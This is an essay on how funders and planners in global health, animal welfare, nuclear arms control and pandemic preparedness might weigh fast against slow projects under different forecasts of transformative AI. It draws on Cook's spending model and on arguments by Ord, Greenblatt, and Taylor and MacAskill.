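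The same reader also doubted that AI would reach the poorest countries quickly. Rethink Priorities gives reasons to agree. A new diagnostic tool still needs trained staff, supply chains and clinics, which many poor countries lack. Mobile money in East Africa reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but there is much less evidence that it made the whole economy more productive. If AI took exactly ten more years to change the lives of people who had taken the deworming tablets, deworming would keep 35 per cent of its value under a five-year median timeline, instead of 9 per cent.

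Before AI ends poverty, it could also change how much schooling is worth. Rethink Priorities fears that automation in rich countries will close off low-wage manufacturing, historically the most reliable way for countries to escape poverty. Children would gain little from learning skills for jobs that no longer exist, but if growth slowed, any skills that still raised earnings would matter more.

### What funders have done

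AI played a small part in one funder's recent decision to spend more on global health. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced the increase from the $175 million the foundation had promised for the year. The foundation mainly acted because it expected much more money for such programmes in future, from its main partner and from others. It wanted to fill funding gaps now and help charities grow enough to use the money that might follow.

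Coefficient Giving called AI a "secondary factor". It expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that global health needs fewer donations. A higher chance of this, or an earlier date, is a reason to spend a fixed sum sooner. If donations became worthless at the transition and invested money grew by 5 per cent a year, waiting one year would reduce the money's expected value by about 1 per cent with a median forecast of 12 years until the transition, 9 per cent with five years and 26 per cent with two.

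Spending faster means funding less cost-effective work. To use the extra money, Coefficient Giving halved its standard for cost-effectiveness and will now pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives these reasons for rapid growth: a research team that has grown from 38 to 79 people, more experience, larger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a lower threshold for funding. AI timelines are not among them. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how staff asked AI for at least 15 criticisms of their work on each of several programmes, which is useful regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

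Some funders think short timelines make certain slow projects more valuable. Mousa (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, invited proposals for global health work that takes transformative AI seriously. Even if AI designed drugs quickly, trials and approval would still delay them. Poor countries would therefore need places to run trials and regulators who can judge the results, and both take years to build. If that work began only once the new drugs existed, patients would wait longer for them. One possible grant Mousa lists is for preparing a new institution to bring AI's benefits to the poor, similar to those that now buy vaccines for poor countries.

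This work is slow, but it can finish after transformative AI arrives, as long as it is ready when the first useful drugs are. Some of its value would come after transformative AI, and almost none of that value would count under the cut-off assumption.

### Cook's model of fast and slow spending

In 2022, Tristan Cook modelled how a global health or animal welfare funder should divide its money between *fast* and *slow* spending as transformative AI approaches. Fast spending, such as buying pain relief, helps only in the year it happens. Slow spending, such as improving a child's education or a country's animal welfare laws, also helps in later years. Cook thought most of the best projects in these fields were slow.

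The funder has money M, which earns interest at a rate i. It spends x a year on fast projects and y on slow ones. The money changes each year by

iM − x − y

Slow projects build up a stock of benefits, B. New spending adds to the stock, with diminishing returns, while a fraction w of it fades away each year. The stock therefore changes by

c·yᵃ − wB

Here c measures how productive slow spending is, and a is less than 1 if each extra pound achieves less than the one before. The funder then chooses x and y over time to get the largest possible total of

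[(k·x)ᵇ + B] × S(t)

where k and b do for fast spending what c and a do for slow spending, and S(t) is again the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived. Cook also discounts later years for other reasons, such as non-AI catastrophes or a shortage of good projects. A final term covers the chance that the funder gets a year's warning of transformative AI and spends everything it has left on fast projects.

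Cook worked through two examples. In both, the best fast projects do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run, before adjusting for AI or discounting. Both also assume that money grows by 5 per cent a year, that the extra discount rate is 3 per cent, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of a year's warning before transformative AI. The first example gives transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75 per cent chance by 2061. The second moves those dates to 2030 and 2040, with all else equal. The funder spends more on fast projects in the second example. It also funds some in the first, partly because it has already funded the best slow ones.

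A simpler calculation with a constant hazard rate shows roughly where the balance tips. If a slow project does one unit of good in its first year and 20 in the long run, its benefits fade by about 5 per cent a year. After adding the 3 per cent discount rate and a hazard rate h, its total value is

1 / (0.05 + 0.03 + h)

The slow project is worth 12.5 units without AI, 7.3 with a median AI timeline of 12 years, 4.6 with five years and 2.3 with two. A fast project is worth five units in every case, so the two are worth the same when the median is a little under six years. Because of diminishing returns, the funder would still buy some of each.

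Cook warned that the model was sensitive to its inputs and was meant for illustration, not for making decisions. The result depends on the assumption that fast projects do five times as much good in the first year. If they did only twice as much, slow projects would be better even with a two-year median. The final spending spree would also be hard to carry out. Coefficient Giving points out that charities need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so a funder couldn't expect them to use several years' money in one year. Cook recognised part of this problem and suggested building the capacity for rapid spending in advance.

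One reader wondered whether the idea also applied to treatments that are too expensive to fund for a lifetime but affordable for a few years, such as some HIV therapy, if AI would then provide a cure. If the median time to the AI transition is five years, a patient who would otherwise need 40 years of treatment would need an expected seven years before the transition. But a charity that planned for seven years would have to keep paying if AI came late or if the cure didn't reach the patient.

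### Why not switch to AI?

The strongest criticism of Cook's model concerned its purpose. Jackson Wagner wrote that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder to become convinced that AI is about to transform the world and then put everything into quick welfare improvements instead of trying to influence that change. Wagner thought most global health funders must believe that transformative AI is unlikely this century. Otherwise, they would need a special reason to stay in global health, such as believing that they could not affect AI.

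Cook replied that work on health and animals is worthwhile in itself, and predicted that people would accept the idea more easily as transformative AI came closer. Donors had already set aside a lot of money for these causes, so Cook thought it was worth asking how to spend it well, even if there was only a small chance to use the answer. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a February 2025 discussion, Wagner said the criticism was aimed at very large donors, and that individuals who gave to effective health charities were doing something very admirable.

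In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, published in August 2026, Conrad put the chance of transformative AI within one to six years at 50 per cent or more. Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, thinks that colleagues outside AI have prepared for a large influx of new money but not for the problems themselves to change. Conrad wrote that health and climate funders made a similar mistake when they failed to prepare for the roughly even chance that Donald Trump would win the 2024 election and cut programmes they relied on.

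A reader found it odd to accept such short timelines but stay in another field. Conrad agreed that people should consider moving, but thought few would, partly because experienced funders of health or animal work are often worse at choosing AI grants than someone from an AI organisation. Conrad also admitted that staying might be a form of denial. Wagner's objection therefore applies more strongly to a foundation that can hire new staff than to someone who has worked on malaria for 15 years. If a foundation must spend its money on health, the objection doesn't help it choose between bed nets and deworming.

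### Cages, cultured meat and values

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens from intensive farms. Campaigners can try to improve conditions on those farms, replace the animals with other sources of protein, or persuade people to care more about animals. One AI safety worker who replied to Häberli's post would otherwise have chosen animal projects that produce results within five years, which favours improving farm conditions.

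Even laws on cages take effect at very different speeds. Californians voted in November 2018 to require cage-free eggs, and the rule took effect in January 2022. The European Union agreed in July 1999 to ban the barest cages for laying hens, but gave farmers until January 2012 to comply. Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, took almost ten years to go from the first public tasting of a burger in London to its first sale in the United States.

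| Change | Time taken | In time, median 12 years | In time, median 5 years | In time, median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's cage-free egg rule | 3 years 2 months | 83% | 64% | 33% |
| First cultured burger to first US sale | Almost 10 years | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| EU ban on barren cages | 12½ years | 49% | 18% | 1% |

If the median time to transformative AI is five years and each law would otherwise last indefinitely, a reform as quick as California's gives hens an expected 4.7 years of protection before transformative AI, and one as slow as the EU's gives them 1.3 years. The first sale of cultured meat is a much smaller achievement than either law, since cultured meat is still a tiny part of what people eat.

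AI might make current research on cultured meat unnecessary, but people disagree about whether it would then end animal farming. Clatterbuck's team at Rethink Priorities argued that even if AI found a much cheaper way to produce cultured meat, companies would probably need years to build the factories. One reader expected this to take perhaps two years. AI could skip years of gradual improvement and design factories that are faster to build, and investors with proof that the method worked could pay for many factories at once. People might also become rich enough to pay for much better treatment of the remaining farmed animals.

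Clatterbuck accepted that building factories for cultivated meat was a weak point in the team's argument, and moved the emphasis to law and culture. Richer people often buy meat from better-treated animals, but they may not want cultivated meat. Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024, and other states have followed. Farming companies will have AI too, and could use it to farm animals more intensively and sell more meat. But Clatterbuck thought a very large price difference might change the culture quite quickly.

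If the main obstacle is legal, faster science makes slow legal work more valuable. For example, Conrad says funders should view policy and regulatory advocacy for alternative proteins more favorably if AI will speed up the research. Preventing a ban on cultured meat in 2027 might achieve little that year, when there is hardly any to sell, but a great deal once it became cheaper than chicken. Clatterbuck similarly suggests that outlawing a new method of intensive farming now is worth more if AI will make that method possible.

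Conrad believes some neglected projects would do 10 to 100 times as much good as a funder's usual minimum if transformative AI arrives fairly soon. A project at the bottom of that range would be worth funding if the chance of that were above 10 per cent, even if the project achieved nothing otherwise. Conrad puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25 to 60 per cent. But the multiples are guesses from a quickly written post, and such projects may be hard to find.

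Work on values takes the longest to have an effect, but its effect could perhaps be the largest. One participant in the discussion of Häberli's post expected AI to end farming as we know it if humanity survived. Cultured meat would be cheaper and better, almost nobody would want the few remaining animals to suffer, and preventing their suffering would cost almost nothing. The participant worried that AI might permanently lock in values that people would reject if they thought carefully, and so cause enormous suffering. Preventing that would matter more than any present reform.

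An animal advocate was less hopeful about AI that follows ordinary human values. Most people are nearly indifferent to farmed animals, the advocate argued, and many countries still allow foie gras. An AI that faithfully reflected majority opinion might protect pets and ignore chickens. Public opinion also changes slowly. In American polls, 6 per cent of people called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4 per cent in 2023. The advocate therefore thought campaigners should focus on the people who develop AI.

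Few people decide what values AI models are trained to have, and they revise their models several times a year, so a campaign to persuade them could succeed in months. The next revision could also undo that success. A company that trained its AI to care more about chickens than its customers do would face pressure to change it back, and could resist more easily if more of the public already shared that concern.

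## Planning for early dates or for the whole range

A planner with a forecast must still decide which of its dates to prepare for. Someone who thinks transformative AI could arrive in 2028 or in 2045 might work only on projects that would help by 2028, or support some projects for each date. People who work on AI risk have debated this choice all year. Several of their arguments depend on conditions in their own field, so people who work on other problems, such as nuclear war or pandemics, have to check whether those arguments apply to theirs.

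### Preparing for every plausible date

In the March essay for Forethought, Ord used experts' disagreements and doubts to argue against narrow forecasts of any kind. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think the other side is very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, but between equally good judges that happens half the time. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had very different medians, but their ranges were wide and overlapped a good deal.

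Wide uncertainty about AI timelines doesn't justify planning for whichever date is most convenient. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord compares a minister who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano, who hears that it has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord suggests that the town should have an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which take longer. A town with only the evacuation plan would waste the extra time if the volcano didn't erupt for a decade. The city's mask stockpile is like the evacuation plan, and its filter refit is like the earthworks.

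Ord recommends *hedging*, which here means giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for them. He wants governments, universities and civil society to do more of it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond this and are betting on an early date, though he admits that it is hard to see everything they are doing. One reader disagreed, having found almost no research on how AI problems other than alignment could be solved if AI came soon.

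Many people who write building codes or draft arms treaties are probably more like Ord's ministers than the AI researchers. If they plan as though the next 20 years will resemble the last 20, Ord's reasoning implies they should do more fast work, even though he wrote the essay partly to defend slow work.

In defence of slow work, Ord guesses that an option taking five to ten years would still be the best choice about half the time. In the interview, he adds that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternatives. This holds even on much shorter timelines than his. With a two-year median and a constant hazard rate, a five-year project keeps 18 per cent of its expected value, so one with a tenfold advantage is still nearly twice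 as good as a project that produces its benefits immediately. A ten-year project keeps only 3 per cent and would need a 32-fold advantage to match the immediate one.

The argument helps a slow project only if that project was the best one to begin with. In the earlier comparison of respirators with clean air, respirators prevented 14 times as many infections per dollar even with a 12-year median, so a government choosing between them should buy respirators first whichever forecast it uses. Clean air may be the better project for a specialist in building standards, who could do little to speed up a respirator order.

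Ord also points out that if advanced AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, a war over Taiwan, high unemployment and strong public feeling about AI. People who plan for that date should be more open to ideas that can't work now and less attached to ones that suit present conditions. This advice fits arms control well, because although the United States and Russia aren't negotiating now, the United States will hold two presidential elections before 2035, and a government then might be willing to take up a draft treaty that looks pointless today.

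Such preparation can take a lot of thought. Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were giving up bombers. Somebody eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them from above. Ord thinks people who dismiss checks on AI development after a few hours' thought would have missed ideas like this. A few experts on nuclear verification could look for more such ideas while no talks are under way.

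### Concentrating on early dates

Ryan Greenblatt, a reader of Ord's essay who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave even odds of fully automated AI research within five years. Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. Deferring to other experts would widen Greenblatt's forecast and make its median somewhat later, but not by enough to change that advice.

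Greenblatt's main argument concerns *leverage*, or how much a unit of work achieves if a given timeline turns out to be correct. It includes Cotton-Barratt's point that fewer people will have worked on a danger that comes early. Plans for an early date are also easier to make, because less will have changed by then. Greenblatt thinks that an early arrival would be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove, and that people think more practically about events that are close.

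These reasons apply unevenly to other problems. Neglectedness is a weak reason to favour early dates in nuclear policy, where decades of past work reduce the advantage to a factor of about 1.3 in Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model. If the field keeps losing funders and staff, an extra specialist could matter more in 2040 than in 2028. Biosecurity looks more like AI safety. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) write in *Biosecurity Strategy* that measures to reduce the danger of engineered pathogens exist, but the teams to research and deploy them do not. If those teams form over the next decade, someone who joins now will do work nobody else would have done, which may not be true of someone who joins in 2036.

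The advantage of planning for a familiar world also depends on the kind of work. Negotiators who want a freeze on warheads in 2027 know which leaders they must persuade and what each has already refused, but they would know neither if they were planning for 2040. An engineer designing air filters gains little from aiming at the earlier date, because a filter will trap particles in 2040 as well as it does now.

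Greenblatt's claim about danger may be backwards for nuclear war. If AI arrives early, there are fewer years before then in which a war could happen, so there is less nuclear risk to remove, unless AI raises the yearly chance of war enough to make up for the shorter period.

When people plan for early dates, their practical thinking is the part that carries over best to planning for the whole range. A hospital manager can count the staff who would need respirators in 2028 and find a room to store the respirators, but nobody can plan a national programme that ends in 2046 in that much detail.

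Greenblatt also expects work aimed at an early date to stay useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at a late date would if AI comes early. A researcher who studies today's AI models will still have the skill and the results in 2035. Some fast nuclear work lasts just as well, since Washington and Moscow still have a direct line more than 60 years after they opened the first one. But a stockpile of disposable masks that the city fills in 2028 and never renews will protect nobody in 2038. Among slower projects, a refit done room by room is still useful if AI comes early, but a treaty that takes effect only at the end is not.

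Rushed work can also do lasting harm. In reply to Greenblatt, one reader objected that AI companies use the belief that AI is coming soon to justify pushing it forward themselves. In a milder example, a government might fill schools with far-UVC lamps to clean the air before anyone had studied the effects of years of exposure. If the lamps turned out to damage children's eyes, parents might reject safer models for decades.

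People who focus on early dates can still do field building. In another comment, Greenblatt calls building a community of people concerned with the long-term future "pretty underdone" and recommends more retreats in particular. Greenblatt is also sympathetic to more outreach to students and school pupils, but less sure about it. Retreats are quick and are partly meant to get people who already have useful skills to act on their beliefs, so they fit a short timeline much better than a new degree course.

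### Forethought's estimates of leverage

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argue that people who compare short and long timelines usually leave something out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without a takeover would be good. They therefore split the value of work on AI into two products:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without one

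value of improving the future = improvement in a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, both estimate the chance that humanity avoids each of four failures that could spoil the future even without a takeover. These are a tiny group seizing nearly all power, a catastrophe such as a war or pandemic, people with poor values being in charge, and a failure to think through or reconcile different values. They multiply the four chances to get a rough value for the future.

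The future is worth 29 per cent more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 54 per cent more on MacAskill's. The main problem with 2027 is that sudden progress could let a few people seize power. Taylor and MacAskill think authoritarian governments such as China's are likely to have more influence by 2045, which lowers the future's value again.

A worker who could cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore choose the 2027 case only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced people who can start at once probably meet this condition. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend very large sums effectively before 2028, so Taylor and MacAskill advise them to aim nearer to 2035. The two tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future in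 other ways plan for dates ten or more years away, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

These estimates don't account for how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 should usually prepare for 2027, even if their work would achieve half as much in that case. The estimates are also fragile. Taylor and MacAskill write that a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could have made the short timeline look best.

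Nuclear and pandemic work belongs mostly in the second product. Because the estimates include a chance of catastrophe for each date, they can show when a given proportional cut in that chance would be worth most. The last two rows of the table come from halving each person's estimate of that chance and leaving their other three estimates unchanged.

| Date when AI research is fully automated | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
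|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future without takeover, Taylor (2027 = 1) | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Value of a future without takeover, MacAskill (2027 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Chance of war, pandemic or similar catastrophe within about a century, Taylor | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Chance of war, pandemic or similar catastrophe within about a century, MacAskill | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Value of halving that chance, Taylor (2027 = 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
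| Value of halving that chance, MacAskill (2027 = 1) | 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Halving the risk is worth roughly two to three times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case, because there is more risk to remove and a better future to protect. The gap would be wider if the calculation included the greater chance of avoiding takeover in the 2035 case. This favours slower nuclear and pandemic work, which could be finished by 2035. But MacAskill notes that catastrophes have little effect on the overall result, and Taylor calls the figures in her own estimate of this risk guesses. The calculation also measures effects on the distant future, so someone who mainly wants to stop people dying in the next few years would give more weight to the early dates.

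Outside AI, the advice for workers and funders may need to be reversed, with funders planning for early dates and workers for later ones. Money spent on a respirator factory, unlike money spent on AI safety, can provide protection within months, so a funder of pandemic work could do a great deal to prepare for early dates. An engineer who specialises in building codes can't make a legislature adopt one by the end of 2027, and may do best by preparing for 2035. In nuclear policy, extra money can't secure a treaty on any timeline, but it can retain the people who would negotiate one.

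### Fast work now and slow work later

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that it is easier to switch from short plans to long ones than from long to short. People who prepared for AI in 2028 can make new plans if it hasn't arrived by 2030, but people who prepared for 2040 can't get back the time if it arrives in 2028. This suggests doing the fast work now and leaving the slow work until it is clear there is time for it.

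How much a city would gain by waiting depends on what it expects to learn. Suppose it agrees with the forecaster who thinks the median time to transformative AI is equally likely to be two years or 20. The city spends a tenth of the refit's budget at the start of each year and stops if transformative AI arrives. If it starts now, it has a 37 per cent chance of finishing in time and expects to spend 60 per cent of the budget. If it waits two years and starts only if AI still hasn't arrived, the chance of finishing falls to 34 per cent and expected spending falls to 48 per cent. Waiting gives the city slightly better value for money but means two more years of dirty air.

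With a constant hazard rate, the chance of finishing and the expected spending would fall by the same proportion, so the city would gain nothing by waiting. It learns something useful from two quiet years only if it was unsure how fast AI was progressing.

The same contributor warned that some slow work can't be rushed later because its steps must be done in order. School outreach and arms treaties are two examples. Some opportunities also disappear while people wait. For example, a veteran arms inspector who retires in 2028 may not be available to train a successor in 2030.

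The contributor also thought that people who expect the current American administration to ignore them might do better by planning for longer timelines. That could be true of campaigners for deep nuclear cuts. If nobody will listen to them before 2029, they would lose little by waiting, as long as they keep their proposals ready.

Planning to do slow work later helps only if people eventually switch to it. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suspected that people worried about AI would reach 2028, decide that their timelines had been a little too short, and keep believing that AI was imminent. Valentine asked them to commit to a serious rethink that year if the situation felt much as it had in 2025. A planner who always believes that AI is five years away might never start a ten-year project, even over 30 years. Setting a date in advance, such as January 2029, to decide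 whether to begin the refit would make this less likely.

A missed date is only weak evidence of a long delay, though. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Anyone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done quite well. In January 2029 the planner should therefore consider how AI research is going as well as the date.

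### Dividing the dates between people

Ord prefers that people specialise, and says in the interview that it would be a mistake for everyone to make the same bet. A community needs somebody preparing for each plausible date, but no individual has to prepare for all of them. People who can achieve something now should do so, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior government post over ten years should usually take it.

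Suppose a procurement officer could provide 10 units of protection by year 2 by buying respirators, or 4 units by year 10 by working on building codes. A ventilation engineer working on the same projects could provide 2 units by year 2 or 12 units by year 10. The table shows how much of their combined protection would be ready, on average, before transformative AI arrives, assuming a constant hazard rate for its arrival.

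| How they divide the work | Median 12 years | Median 5 years | Median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each spends half their time on each project | 9.8 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Both buy respirators | 10.7 | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| The officer buys respirators and the engineer works on codes | 15.6 | 10.6 | 5.4 |

The engineer should specialise if the median forecast is 12 or five years, but help with the respirators if it is two years, despite being much worse at that work. Ord's advice to follow one's strengths therefore depends on the forecast, though less than a choice between two equally good projects would.

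The engineer might spend three years on a building code and then see AI make it irrelevant. Ord thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel in such a case. The choice could still have been right given what the engineer knew, just as it can be right to insure a house that never burns down.

Specialisation also requires enough people. AI safety has more than a thousand full-time workers, so it can assign some to plan for 2028 and others to plan for 2040. Nuclear policy has little philanthropic money and few new entrants, so the same expert may have to both draft this year's proposal for a freeze and preserve the knowledge needed for a treaty in the 2030s.

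### Advice after the November forecasts

METR's report and the forecasts that followed it have changed some people's advice. Three days after Lifland and colleagues published their forecast, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months, and should probably switch to ones that could. Jurkovic suggests pressing AI companies for a pause or a much slower pace, lobbying California's government for the same, and lobbying Washington too if a severe AI incident happens within the following six months. Technical researchers outside the companies could develop the measurements that a pause would need.

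Others moved in the same direction with more reservations. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, now thinks that enormous changes may come within months, but reports Christiano's warning that timelines are highly uncertain. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. On this view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Ord's interview took place before METR's report, when the median was still 2038.

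This advice is for people working on AI, and its deadline of 6 to 12 months doesn't carry over directly to other problems. Jurkovic chose that deadline because a pause might come too late once AI systems are improving themselves. A respirator that arrives after 18 months could still save a nurse's life if a pandemic came in the 19th month, unless AI had already changed the world completely. Nuclear and pandemic specialists have a stronger reason than before to start with the work they can finish soonest, such as taking weapons off alert or fitting better filters in hospitals that already have ducts, but they have no similar reason to drop everything that takes longer than a year.

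The campaign for a pause could also restore much of the value of slow work. With a two-year median timeline, a ten-year project has about a 3 per cent chance of finishing in time. A 1 in 5 chance that governments or companies would soon stop development for ten years would raise that to more than 22 per cent. Someone who thinks a long pause is a real possibility therefore has a reason to keep a few slow projects going, even if they expect AI to arrive very soon without a pause.
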